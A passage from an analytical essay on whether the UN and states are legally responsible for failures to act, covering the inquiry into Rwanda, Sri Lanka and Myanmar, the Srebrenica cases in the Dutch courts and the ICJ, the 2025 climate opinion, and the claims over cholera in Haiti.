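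The United Nations inquiry blamed almost everyone. It found that Annan and Riza should have briefed Boutros-Ghali on the cable, and that the Council should have been told of a plan to exterminate Tutsi by February at the latest, when it was clear that Habyarimana had done nothing. The inquiry did not fault Annan and Riza for forbidding the raid, because the Council had deliberately weakened UNAMIR's role in controlling weapons, but it thought they should have asked the Council to correct the mandate. This distinction seems fair, since a raid could have gone badly wrong and informing the Council carried much less risk. Even if Han is right that the Secretariat could hardly have concluded from the cable that genocide was coming, it could still have passed the warning on.

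The inquiry found the Council's April decision "difficult to justify" and deplored some states' reluctance to use the word genocide. It concluded that Boutros-Ghali, who was away from New York for much of the period, could have argued harder for reinforcements. It also criticized the great majority of member states for offering neither troops nor equipment. Carlsson included Sweden among the countries that had abandoned Rwanda.

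When a journalist asked whether Annan had been negligent, Carlsson replied that his job was to find out the truth, not to enforce accountability. The inquiry made 14 recommendations, none of which was to discipline an official or compensate survivors. Annan accepted all the conclusions, including those about himself, and expressed "deep remorse" on the UN's behalf.

The list of interviewees in United Nations (1999) shows that some of the officials involved in 1994 had since been promoted. Hedi Annabi, who had run the Africa section in Annan's department, was an assistant secretary-general for peacekeeping. Maurice Baril, to whom Dallaire had addressed the cable, was Canada's chief of defence staff. These promotions came before the findings, so they do not show that anyone rewarded a proven failure. But the findings did little visible harm to Annan's career, since member states gave him a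 second term in 2001.

The Security Council did not meet to discuss the report until April 2000. According to United Nations (2000), the American representative admitted that "we failed", and Rwanda's representative asked for a "mini-Marshall plan" to help the survivors. Namibia's representative said that members still thought first about troop numbers and costs when they considered new missions.

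### Why an omission needs its own theory

The inquiry left open whether the UN had also broken the law. In *Reflections on role responsibility*, Klabbers (2017) begins with Rwanda and asks whether an organization can be legally responsible for failing to act. He finds that lawyers have paid little attention to omissions, and that both the literature and the 2011 Articles treat an omission as the mirror image of an act.

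Rwanda shows why that approach does not work well. If soldiers shoot a prisoner, investigators can ask whose soldiers they were. But more than 180 UN member states, every organ of the UN and every other international organization failed to stop the genocide. Investigators cannot use rules of attribution to narrow that list until someone establishes who should have acted.

An omission may also happen without anyone making a decision. In November 1993 Dallaire sent headquarters draft rules of engagement that would have required UNAMIR to use all available means to stop crimes such as executions and attacks on refugees. Headquarters never formally replied, so there was no refusal to review, and confusion about which rules applied lasted into the genocide.

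Some of the worst failures in Rwanda were arguably acts rather than omissions. The Security Council passed a resolution to cut the peacekeeping force. On 11 April, Belgian peacekeepers left a technical school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken refuge with them, and soldiers and militia waiting outside massacred many of them. A lawyer could treat both events as wrongful withdrawals and so avoid some of the difficulty of proving an omission. But withdrawing protection is normally wrong only if it was owed, so the lawyer would still have to establish a duty to protect.

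### Whether the UN was in a position to act

Klabbers also requires that the organization was in a position to act, as the UN clearly was in January 1994. Headquarters could have informed the Council, and Dallaire was ready to raid the cache with overwhelming force and to call off the operation if it looked too risky. The inquiry accepted that seizing 135 weapons would not have decided the outcome of the genocide, but thought that refusing to allow the raid showed the extremists that UNAMIR would not act firmly against such caches.

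It is less clear whether UNAMIR had the means to act by April. The inquiry thought that 2,500 troops ought to have been enough to halt the massacres or at least contain them, and UNAMIR nominally had about that many. But most of its units had only one or two days' drinking water, and ammunition was short. Dallaire had asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy. Within days the Bangladeshi contingent had stopped responding to his headquarters. He later told a Belgian Senate commission that he had lacked the forces to rescue the ten captured Belgians.

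The UN should not be able to rely fully on its mission's weakness as an excuse, since it helped cause that weakness. The Secretariat had let the shortages continue for six months, and the Council had repeatedly pressed the mission to save money. A better test would be whether the organization could have acted if it had prepared as its task required. Otherwise a body could escape responsibility by keeping itself too weak to do its job.

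Several member states were able to act. Within days of the crash, Belgium, France, Italy and the United States mounted operations to evacuate foreigners. In June, France and its partners found thousands of troops for a separate operation in Rwanda, while UN officials were still trying to find troops for the force the Council had authorized in May.

### Whether a mandate creates a duty

Finally, Klabbers argues that an organization's mandate can, in some circumstances, oblige it to act. Such a duty is a "role responsibility", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for the duties attached to a position, such as a ship captain's duty to look after the passengers. In many countries a passer-by who lets a stranger drown commits no offence, but a lifeguard has a duty to help. States set up the UN to maintain international peace and security, and its Charter gives the Security Council primary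 responsibility for doing so. On this view, the UN had a duty to act in Rwanda that most other organizations did not have.

A role can limit duties as well as create them. In a research plan in the Jean Monnet Program's *Jan Klabbers*, Klabbers suggests that it may be too simple to apply everyday moral impulses to organizations with a particular task. He later gave the example of the UN refugee agency, whose mandate concerns refugees and so gives it no clear legal duty to people who already live where a government wants to put a refugee camp.

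The argument has some basis in existing law. In the 1980 opinion that also mentioned "general rules", the International Court of Justice held that an organization's internal rules bind it. Klabbers counts the organization's founding treaty among those rules. If the Charter creates a duty to act, that duty binds the UN even though it has joined no human rights treaties.

The main objection is that the Charter gives the Council wide discretion, which Klabbers himself later called "almost unlimited" over military intervention. Such discretion is hard to reconcile with a duty to send troops, but the mandate might still require the UN to take warnings seriously. The Secretariat would have to pass them on, and the Council would have to consider the danger to civilians.

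The UN clearly failed to do that in early 1994. The cable never reached the Council, and on 15 April its president issued a statement calling for a ceasefire without mentioning the massacres. But a duty to consider would be fairly easy to satisfy. In May the Council, knowing of the killings, deliberated for almost three weeks and then authorized a force that did not arrive in time.

Governments can also write a mandate narrowly to avoid taking on duties. The United States proposed amendments that weakened UNAMIR's mandate, and headquarters then relied on the weaker text to forbid the raid. If duties came only from each mission's mandate, the Council could reduce its responsibility by promising less. Role responsibility therefore works better if it is based on the Charter, but the Charter also gives the Council its widest discretion.

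The inquiry suggested another basis for a duty, arguing that UN peacekeepers lead civilians to expect protection and that the UN must be prepared to respond to that expectation even if the mandate does not mention it. This basis probably explains what was wrong at the technical school better than role responsibility does. The inquiry found evidence that trusting UNAMIR had put some people in greater danger.

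The Genocide Convention of 1948, whose parties undertake to prevent and punish genocide, may also impose a duty on the UN. Toope argues in *Does international law impose a duty upon the United Nations to prevent genocide?* that it obliges the UN to act. He adds that states owe the whole international community a duty to prevent gross violations of human rights, and that the UN shares this duty because it is a collection of states.

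Klabbers rejects the general idea that organizations inherit their members' obligations, because it undermines their separate identity. In the study of the IOM, he does say that the prohibition of genocide may bind organizations without their consent. But a duty not to commit genocide is not obviously a duty to stop someone else from committing it. The inquiry was also cautious, writing that Council members had a particular responsibility to react, "morally if not explicitly under the Convention". Role responsibility would fill this gap, but it remains a proposal.

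### Whether the UN can bear blame apart from its members

The UN depends on its members for troops, so a strict version of Klabbers's second requirement would excuse it almost every time they refused to send any. It seems more reasonable to ask what the organization did with the powers it had. In 1993 the Secretariat expected a refusal and asked for 2,548 troops instead of Dallaire's 4,500. The Council never had to reject his figure publicly, and the Secretariat became partly to blame for a force that was too small. In May 1994 Boutros-Ghali asked for 5,500 troops and wrote to African heads of state to find them. Most of the blame for the shortfall after that belongs to the states that had troops and did not send them. Carlsson later urged the Secretariat to tell the Council exactly what a mission needed, which would at least show who had refused.

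This assumes that the UN itself can be at fault. The political theorist Toni Erskine argues that an institution can have moral duties and bear blame if it has its own procedures for making decisions, remains the same body as its members change, and regards itself as a unit. The UN seems to qualify. It has a permanent staff and voting rules, and it persisted as its membership grew from 51 states to more than 180.

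It is hard to see how the "international community", from which Carlsson wanted an apology, could be at fault as a single body. Clingendael Spectator's *Rwanda 25 years on* (2019) lists some of what the phrase might cover, including the Security Council, individual powers, regional organizations, NGOs and the media. These have no common procedure for making decisions.

Erskine's theory allows both an institution and its members to be at fault, so blaming the UN does not require excusing the governments on the Security Council. A sceptic could still object that the Council is only a place where governments bargain, and there is a real danger that they will hide behind the UN when it is blamed. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of three books on the genocide, takes a similar view to Erskine's. It considers the case against the UN fairly convincing and finds the books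 a devastating indictment of leaders and citizens in the most powerful states as well.

A slightly modified version of Erskine's theory, later applied to Rwanda, divides the UN's failures into communication, deliberation, decision-making and implementation. The cable that never reached the Council was a failure of communication. Deliberation failed when officials and Council members treated the genocide mainly as a broken ceasefire. Decision-making failed when the Council reduced the peacekeeping force, and implementation failed when the new troops did not arrive.

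The handling of the cable is the strongest evidence for blaming the UN separately from its members. Most members did not know about it, so their preferences cannot fully explain why officials kept it from the Council. The missing troops are weaker evidence because only states could supply them. Separating these failures is also useful in practice because the UN can change how it handles warnings much more easily than it can change the Council's structure.

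### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

The UN has since commissioned similar reviews of its conduct in Sri Lanka and Myanmar. In 2012 an internal panel under Charles Petrie, a former UN official, reported on the final months of Sri Lanka's civil war, in 2008 and 2009, when government shelling killed many of the civilians trapped with the Tamil Tiger rebels. In 2019 the Guatemalan diplomat Gert Rosenthal reviewed the UN's work in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018, including 2017, when the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Both reviews called the UN's failure systemic.

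The UN had no peacekeepers in Sri Lanka or Myanmar and could not have stopped either army by force. It could have spoken out more, but some officials feared they would lose the government's cooperation if they criticised it publicly. In Sri Lanka, UN staff compiled casualty figures that their superiors were reluctant to publish. The Petrie panel found that many senior staff in Colombo did not see preventing the killing of civilians as their responsibility. If that is right, they had a much narrower idea of the UN's role than Klabbers does. In Myanmar, some officials favoured quiet diplomacy and others public pressure, and headquarters never settled on a common strategy.

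Much of this had also gone wrong in Rwanda, where UN officials had warnings but prioritized keeping the parties' cooperation, and the Security Council offered little support. The UN had already made two reforms by the time the Rohingya were expelled. It appointed a special adviser on the prevention of genocide in 2004, and after the Petrie report it launched the Human Rights up Front initiative to make the whole organization respond to early signs of abuse.

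This record suggests, but does not prove, that inquiries without sanctions do too little to prevent the next failure. The UN does not commission inquiries into massacres that its reforms may have helped to prevent, so any such successes would be missing from this record. Sanctions might also have made the inquiries less informative, since officials who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet or write less down.

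Even so, the incentives for officials are poor. A government can expel a UN official within days for criticizing it, whereas a review of the official's silence may come years later and blame the system. Rosenthal concluded that responsibility in Myanmar was collective. That may well be accurate, but it gives the next official in the same position little reason to risk speaking out.

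## Srebrenica in the courts

Inquiries like those into Rwanda and Myanmar do not compensate the families of the dead. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed some 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys from the Srebrenica area. The Mothers of Srebrenica, a Dutch foundation representing about 6,000 surviving relatives, and ten individual claimants later sued both the UN and the Netherlands, whose soldiers had been guarding the enclave for the UN. Bosnia and Herzegovina separately sued the government in Belgrade. The judges had to decide what a state or international organization owes for a massacre that it did not commit but might have prevented.

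### The safe area and the Dutch battalion

Srebrenica was a Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia, surrounded by the Bosnian Serb army. In March 1993 the commander of the UN force, General Morillon, told a crowd there that they were under UN protection and that he would not abandon them. A month later the Security Council demanded that all parties treat the town as a "safe area", free from armed attack. In June it gave the UN force a mandate to deter attacks on Srebrenica and five other safe areas, and to use force in self-defence.

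According to the facts set out by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), the force commander estimated that deterring attacks through strength would take about 34,000 more soldiers. The Security Council instead chose a "light option" of about 7,600, which relied on the threat of air power. Srebrenica's defenders had also agreed to hand their weapons to the UN. When the attack came, they repeatedly asked for the weapons back and the Dutch refused. The UN had promised protection and reduced the residents' ability to protect themselves, which makes the case for a duty to act stronger than it was in most of Rwanda.

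The Dutch battalion, Dutchbat, nominally had about 400 lightly armed infantry. By July 1995 it was below strength because Bosnian Serb forces had stopped soldiers from returning from leave, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013) records. In May, after NATO air strikes, the Bosnian Serbs had taken hundreds of UN soldiers hostage. The UN commander in Bosnia then passed on a directive that carrying out the mandate was "secondary to the security of UN personnel".

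The Bosnian Serbs attacked on 6 July. Dutchbat gave up its observation posts one after another and asked several times for air support. Its UN superiors refused some of these requests and left another undecided. Aircraft finally dropped bombs on the afternoon of 11 July, less than two hours before the town fell.

At least 20,000 people then fled to the Dutch base at Potočari, about five kilometres away. Some 5,000 got inside the compound, a disused factory, and the rest camped in a cordoned area next to it. On 12 and 13 July the Bosnian Serbs bused them out. Dutch soldiers made a corridor from vehicles and tape and led people through it in groups. Bosnian Serb soldiers pulled the men out of the line. Several Dutch soldiers saw war crimes, but the battalion reported hardly any of them to its UN superiors until the evacuation was over.

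The people inside the compound, including about 350 men, left last, late on 13 July. Major Franken, the battalion's deputy commander, had faxed a list of 251 names to various authorities, hoping to give the men some protection. The battalion then let the men walk out to the buses with their families.

### Why the case against the UN failed

The relatives began their case in The Hague in 2007. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity, which it did not do in this case. The Dutch courts upheld that immunity at every level, ending with the Supreme Court in April 2012 (Strasbourg Observers blog, 2013).

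The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the Netherlands had denied them access to a court. The judges had to decide only whether the Netherlands had violated the relatives' rights by recognising the UN's immunity, not whether the UN was to blame for the massacre or should have waived that immunity. In June 2013 they unanimously rejected the complaint.

The relatives had argued that an organization's immunity extends only as far as its functions require. The European Court of Human Rights replied that military operations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council its enforcement powers, are fundamental to the UN's mission. It said that letting national courts judge the Council's "acts and omissions" in this field without the UN's consent would allow individual states to interfere with that mission. The risk of interference is a good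 reason to stop a judge from redirecting troops during a war, but a weaker reason to bar a claim for money 12 years later. Even so, governments might well hesitate to authorize missions if each one could end in a large bill.

The relatives also pointed to the gravity of genocide, which is prohibited by a peremptory norm, one that states cannot contract out of. The court answered that a civil claim does not override immunity merely because it alleges a very grave wrong. The International Court of Justice had said the same about the immunity of states in 2012.

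The relatives' best argument was that they had no other way to pursue their claims. In 1999 the European Court had called the existence of a reasonable alternative a "material factor" in deciding whether an organization's immunity was acceptable, and it now agreed that the relatives had none. The UN's 1993 agreement with Bosnia required a claims commission for such complaints, but apparently nobody ever set one up. The judges held that the lack of an alternative does not by itself make immunity unlawful, and that the Netherlands was not to blame for the UN's failure to provide a way of settling private claims. They probably read the law on immunity correctly, but their ruling left the UN better off for having neglected to create the commission, which might have ruled against it.

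The relatives' claim against the Netherlands survived because the UN had immunity in the Dutch courts but the Dutch state did not. The relatives had feared that the state would also escape liability by blaming everything on the UN. The European Court thought this was not yet certain, because the Court of Appeal in The Hague had been willing to hear two similar claims, by the Mustafić and Nuhanović families. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled for both families in September 2013. It held that the state had acted wrongfully when Dutchbat sent Mustafić and members of Nuhanović's family away from the compound, knowing by then what risks they faced outside.

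### How two bodies can be responsible for one omission

To win, the families had to show that the conduct of soldiers under UN command also counted as conduct of the Netherlands. The effective control test in the 2011 Articles determines only whether the conduct was the UN's. Under the earlier articles on states, people's conduct is attributed to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The same conduct can meet both tests, and the Supreme Court accepted in 2013 that it could be attributed to both the UN and the Netherlands.

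An omission often can't be traced to an order, so the courts looked at who was directing the operation in which it occurred. On the evening of 11 July, the UN's force commander met two senior Dutch officers in Zagreb. The judges found that at 23:00 the UN and the Dutch state together decided that Dutchbat would provide humanitarian aid and prepare the evacuation. From then on, the Netherlands had effective control over how the battalion treated the refugees. Dutchbat's failure to keep the men back two days later was part of the operation that the UN and the Netherlands were directing together.

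The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the Netherlands did not have that control before 23:00. The observation posts, the refusal to return weapons and the decisions not to open fire were matters for the UN. The Dutch defence minister had said on television on 10 July that the safety of Dutch personnel was the top priority, but the courts did not treat this statement as control over any particular decision.

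The relatives argued that the state should be responsible for whatever it had the power to prevent. The Supreme Court rejected this and required actual participation and direction, which seriously limits claims about omissions. The court had some reason to do so. A government can nearly always recall its troops, so the relatives' rule would have made it responsible for almost everything its troops did under UN command. But the court's rule exposes a government that gets involved in a crisis to more liability than one that stays out. It also meant that the failure to defend the town was attributable only to the UN, which could not be sued.

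### The men inside the compound

The Dutch judges applied ordinary Dutch tort law, with a due diligence standard drawn from European human rights law. They asked whether Dutchbat's commanders knew, or reasonably should have known, of a real risk to the men's lives, and whether they failed to take measures reasonably expected of them. The judges had to allow for the war, the time pressure and the limited resources.

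There was strong evidence that the commanders knew the men were in danger. By the evening of 12 July, Franken was receiving more and more reports of gross violence against them. A Dutch lieutenant had seen the prisoners' identity papers piled in the garden of a house where they were held, and said that he "could smell death" there. Soldiers in the compound heard single shots at intervals during the night, and by the next morning the commanders knew that nine bodies had been found. Franken was unsure whether the Bosnian Serbs would kill all the men, but the Supreme Court held that he did not need to be certain of this.

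It was harder to decide whether the battalion could have done anything, and the three Dutch courts disagreed. The Hague District Court (2014) held the state liable for the men deported from the compound. In 2017 the Court of Appeal found that Dutchbat had acted wrongly in two ways. It had helped the Bosnian Serbs separate the men outside the compound by leading people to the buses in groups, and it had not offered the men inside the choice of staying.

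The Supreme Court upheld only the finding about the men inside the compound. It reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs would have removed the men outside whatever Dutchbat did, and that by continuing to help, the Dutch soldiers at least kept women, children and elderly people from being crushed in the rush for the buses. But the Bosnian Serbs did not know about the 350 men inside because they could not see them, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019).

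The state objected that the men would have refused to leave their families, so Dutchbat would have had to hold them back by force. The judges answered that Dutchbat only had to warn the men and let them choose, and that men who knew what Dutchbat knew would have stayed. The state also pleaded shortages of food, water and medicine, but supplies that could not keep 5,000 people alive might have sustained 350 for a while. If the Bosnian Serbs had found the men and threatened to attack, Dutchbat could still have reconsidered. This reasoning seems right even allowing for hindsight, because a warning would have required very little of Dutchbat and left its other options open.

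### What a lost chance is worth

The courts still had to estimate the men's chance of escaping if they had been warned. The Court of Appeal put it at 30 per cent, mainly because the Bosnian Serbs had so far left the UN troops in the compound alone. The Supreme Court thought this proved little, because the Bosnian Serbs had not yet had any reason to attack. Once they found the men, they could have blocked supplies or threatened to use their far greater firepower, and effective air support was unlikely. But an open assault on UN troops might have caused international outrage, and diplomatic pressure might have worked in time. The Supreme Court called the chance small "but not negligible" and estimated it at 10 per cent.

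The state was liable for that percentage of the relatives' loss. For a hypothetical family loss of 100,000 euros, the rulings work out as follows.

| Approach | Chance of survival lost | Payment to one family | Payment for 350 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, with proof that survival was more likely than not | 10% or 30% | €0 | €0 |
| Court of Appeal, 2017 | 30% | €30,000 | €10.5 million |
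| Supreme Court, 2019 | 10% | €10,000 | €3.5 million |

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a family has to prove that its relative would probably have lived. Nobody could prove that here, so a body that failed to give the warning would owe no more than one that gave it. If the court compensates the lost chance instead, it only has to estimate how likely a better outcome was, and the defendant pays in proportion. This is the most practical way so far to deal with uncertainty about what would have happened, and it gives a body some reason to act even when success is unlikely.

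The total of €3.5 million equals full compensation for 35 of the 350 deaths, or one tenth. But the men's fates were linked, since most might have lived if the Bosnian Serbs had held back and perhaps none would have otherwise. The award therefore almost certainly does not match the harm caused in this case. Across many such cases, however, the payments would roughly match the harm that the omissions caused, provided that the judges' estimates were right on average.

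That proviso matters because two courts considered much the same facts, without statistics, and one arrived at three times the other's figure. Another difficulty is that a failure to prepare makes the lost chance smaller. The Supreme Court's estimate was low partly because the battalion was outgunned and had received very little air support, and both resulted from earlier decisions by the UN and its members. A court could correct for this by asking what the chance would have been if the defendant had prepared properly, but here the earlier failures were not attributable to the Netherlands.

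The sums are also small compared with the total loss from the massacre. The 350 men were about 5 per cent of the 7,000 dead, so if every family's loss were equal, a tenth of their families' loss would be about half of one per cent of the total. The ten individual claimants got no damages because their relatives had been outside the compound or in the woods, and Dutch law did not allow the foundation to claim money. The court declared that the state had acted wrongfully and left the families of the 350 men to claim damages separately.

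DW's *Netherlands partially responsible for Srebrenica massacre* (2019) reported that the Dutch government accepted the verdict the same day. Dawn's *Dutch state accepts partial liability for Srebrenica deaths* (2019) reported that Munira Subašić, one of the plaintiffs, said they would go on to the European Court.

### Serbia's duty to prevent genocide

Bosnia's case against Serbia produced the fullest judicial account of what a duty to prevent requires. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, but that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it. The court also found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide.

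The duty is one of due diligence, and a state breaches it if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped. Two things determine how much it has to do:

- It must be aware of the danger. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It does not have to be certain.
- It must have some capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. This depends on distance, on political and other links, and on what international law allows the state to do.

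Belgrade had funded and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, and the court thought no other party to the Convention had comparable influence over it. Belgrade also knew of the deep hatred in the area. On 14 July a European Union negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed President Slobodan Milošević to let aid agencies reach the people of Srebrenica and register the prisoners. Serbia could not show that it had done anything in response. It said it had been powerless, which the judges found hard to reconcile with its known influence.

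The court required less knowledge for failing to prevent genocide than for complicity in it. To be complicit, Serbia would have had to help the killers while knowing that they intended genocide, and Bosnia could not prove that Belgrade had learned of the plan in time. For failure to prevent, awareness of a serious risk was enough. Omissions are usually harder to bring before a judge, but this one was the only charge concerning the massacre itself that Bosnia could prove.

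The International Court also refused to excuse a state that proves its efforts would have failed. Such a claim is hard to test, and several states acting together might succeed where one would not. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch ruling on the men outside the compound, where futility was the main reason for finding no wrong. The difference is defensible, because Dutchbat was protecting other people by continuing to help, whereas Serbia had no such competing duty. But if the men outside had any chance, the International Court's approach would suggest considering how small it was when setting damages, rather than when deciding whether there was a wrong.

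On reparation, the court said it would award compensation only if it could conclude "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that efforts by Serbia would have averted the genocide. It could not, so it held that a declaration of the breach was sufficient. According to an abstract in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, Bosnia had not explicitly asked for monetary compensation, so the case was not an ideal test. But the court's reasoning allows only full compensation or none. If the judges had put the chance of success at one in ten and followed the later Dutch method, Serbia would have owed a tenth of the loss.

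It is uncertain how far this test applies beyond states. The UN is not a party to the Genocide Convention, and the International Court expressly declined to lay down a rule for every duty of prevention. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the duty to prevent genocide was too general for a private person to enforce directly in a Dutch court, so the Mothers of Srebrenica had to rely on tort law. The International Court did say that states keep their own duty even after they have called on the UN to act. A government therefore cannot fulfil its duty just by referring a crisis to the Security Council.

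### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the same court applied similar reasoning to climate change, a much slower harm. The UN General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate, and what follows if their "acts and omissions" cause significant harm. The court answered that a state's failure to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions may be an internationally wrongful act, as quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). Its examples include licensing fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels. Both are acts, so the court was evidently not much concerned with whether a breach takes the form of an act or an omission.

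Companies produce many of the emissions in the climate case, and their conduct does not count as the state's. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the state still has its own duty to regulate private conduct with due diligence. It may be responsible for its own failure if it does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. Serbia was similarly held responsible for doing nothing about killers whose acts were not legally its own.

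The International Court of Justice (2025) called the due diligence standard "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat, and agreed with an earlier ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that riskier activities call for more care. On marine pollution, it said that the necessary measures may include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. A government that passed a strict law and never enforced it would therefore probably fall short. But what due diligence requires also depends on a state's means.

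Some of the duties are easier to check. Under the Paris Agreement each state must prepare and submit successive national climate plans, and a state that does not do so breaches that obligation, whatever happens to the temperature. A complainant therefore does not have to prove that a plan would have made a difference. The court added that governments do not have complete discretion over the content of the plans, because each plan must reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". This is a useful precedent for reviewing discretionary decisions, although it would be difficult to extend to the Security Council, because the Charter sets no comparable standard for the Council's use of its powers.

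The court derived the obligations from climate and other environmental treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. The opinion therefore does not set out a general duty to regulate every dangerous industry, and a claimant concerned with another industry would need a similar legal basis. The opinion is also advisory, so nobody can enforce it directly, though national judges may well rely on it.

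A state that wants compensation must still prove causation. Withers' *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change* (2025) reports that the court kept the requirement of a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" but treated it as flexible. Bosnia had failed to meet this requirement in 2007. Hausfeld adds that a state cannot escape reparation just because others contributed to the same harm. This removes one common excuse for inaction, but it is still unclear how a court would work out how much harm the lack of a regulation had caused.

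## The cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti

In October 2010, UN peacekeepers from Nepal introduced cholera to Haiti, which had not recorded a case in at least a century. The UN's own operation caused the harm, unlike at Srebrenica, where another army did the killing and judges had to work out what the UN or the Dutch might have prevented. By early 2019, when the epidemic ended, Haiti's health ministry had counted about 820,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths in a population of some 11 million. Household surveys suggest that the official count missed many early deaths.

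If the main obstacle to accountability were the difficulty of proving an omission, the Haitian victims should have done far better than they did.

### The camp and the river

The soldiers belonged to MINUSTAH, the UN's stabilization mission in Haiti. Their camp was near Mirebalais, beside a stream that runs into the Artibonite, the country's longest river. Cholera had broken out in Kathmandu shortly before they left Nepal. Within days of their arrival, people who lived near the camp and drank from the stream were falling ill, and patients were soon filling hospitals in the river's delta.

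The mission at first denied any connection. The French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux, who investigated at the Haitian government's request, traced the earliest cases to the village next to the camp. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, appointed a panel of four experts, who reported in May 2011. They found haphazard plumbing that could have leaked toilet waste into the stream, and an open sewage pit that could have overflowed in heavy rain. They concluded that human activity had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain of cholera. But they also pointed to Haiti's poor water and sanitation, attributed the outbreak to a "confluence of circumstances", and said no group or individual was at fault.

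Later in 2011 geneticists compared the bacteria from Haiti with 24 samples from Nepal. The closest Nepalese samples differed from the Haitian bacteria by only one or two letters in a genome of about four million. A local strain would hardly have matched so closely, which is evidence against some scientists' suggestion that cholera already lived in Haiti's coastal waters and multiplied after the earthquake of January 2010. In 2013 the four members of the panel, no longer working for the UN, wrote that the peacekeepers were the most likely source.

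### Acts and omissions in one claim

The victims complained mostly of neglect, although sending troops to Haiti was an act and letting their sewage reach a river was more or less one too. *Responsibility of International Organizations* (2022), a set of lectures by Miguel de Serpa Soares, then the UN's chief lawyer, lists the victims' three main allegations: the UN had not screened its troops adequately for cholera, had not managed the camp's waste properly, and had not taken the right corrective measures once the disease was spreading.

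The distinction between failing to act and acting wrongly matters less here than it did in Rwanda. Anyone who runs a camp, whatever its purpose, has a duty not to pollute the neighbours' drinking water, so the victims did not need to rely on Klabbers's idea of role responsibility or guess how a militia would have reacted to a show of force. Joseph Lewnard and colleagues at Yale estimated in 2016 that preventive antibiotics or rapid tests, costing at most a few dollars per soldier, would have made an outbreak much less likely.

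The third allegation is harder to assess because UN agencies did help treat the sick, and nobody can say with much confidence how many of the later deaths a faster response would have prevented. Haiti's lack of clean water also made the epidemic worse. That might justify reducing what the UN owed, but polluters usually remain liable even if the people downstream had no water treatment.

### Why the UN called the claims "not receivable"

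The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which kept the Mothers of Srebrenica from suing the UN, also requires the UN, under section 29, to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contractual disputes and other disputes "of a private law character". This is meant to give people who cannot take the UN to court another way to pursue such claims.

In November 2011 Haitian and American human rights lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 victims. They asked for compensation, a public apology and investment in clean water. Fifteen months later the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" under section 29, because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. Its reply did not specify which matters.

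Serpa Soares gives a fuller defence. The Convention does not define a private-law dispute, so he relies partly on a 1947 account of a similar clause covering the UN's specialized agencies. According to that account, the clause covered matters incidental to an agency's main functions, such as renting offices or buying supplies, but not the functions themselves. He adds that alleging a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) does not make a dispute private, because people can frame almost any grievance as a tort.

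The UN had used this distinction before. In 1996 the Rwandan government asked for a commission to hear claims by 14 of its nationals, who said that peacekeepers had failed to protect them during the genocide. The UN refused. It also refused claims from Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families in Kosovo, who had suffered lead poisoning in camps that the UN's interim administration had set up for displaced people.

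The Rwandan refusal is fairly easy to defend, because a tribunal might have had to decide how many troops the Security Council should have sent. It is much harder to identify a policy question in a claim about a leaking pipe. Disposing of sewage is incidental to peacekeeping, much as renting an office is. The 1947 account also describes private disputes as those that national courts might have heard if the agency had waived its immunity, and courts regularly hear pollution cases.

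Another case from Kosovo makes the UN's position look inconsistent. In 2007 UN police fired tear gas and rubber bullets at demonstrators in Pristina, killing two people. Although controlling a crowd is surely closer to a mission's mandate than plumbing is, the UN treated the resulting claims as ordinary claims for compensation, and its lawyers advised that the usual financial limits did not apply.

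The UN has a better argument about screening. Whether to test every soldier from a country with cholera is a general question about how to deploy peacekeepers, and a tribunal that answered it would be reviewing policy. But the UN could have split the claim and sent only the part about sewage to a tribunal.

In 2016, Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on extreme poverty, made the best-known attack on the refusal, calling it "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". He warned that the UN was putting its own immunity at risk, because judges who see that victims have no alternative may look for ways around it. "Legally indefensible" is probably a little too strong, because nobody defined the clause. Still, the UN decided for itself what the clause covered, in a case where it was the defendant, and no independent body has reviewed that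 decision.

Section 30 of the Convention provides a way to get such a review. If the UN and a member state disagree about the Convention, the International Court of Justice can give an opinion that both must accept as decisive. Haiti's government, which depended heavily on the UN, did not pursue one.

### Immunity, cost and the missing commission

Serpa Soares considers immunity from national courts indispensable to an organization that works in 193 member states. But immunity is usually justified as protection from interference by national judges, which does not explain why peacekeepers should also be immune from an independent tribunal that the UN itself helped set up.

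The UN's agreements with countries that host peacekeepers already provide for a tribunal, called a standing claims commission, with one member from the UN, one from the host government and a jointly appointed chair. According to Serpa Soares, no mission has ever had one. Local boards of four UN staff members review claims instead, so a family that caught cholera from the river cannot get an independent ruling. Companies can, because the UN's commercial contracts provide for arbitration. Vendors have started about 40 cases since the late 1990s.

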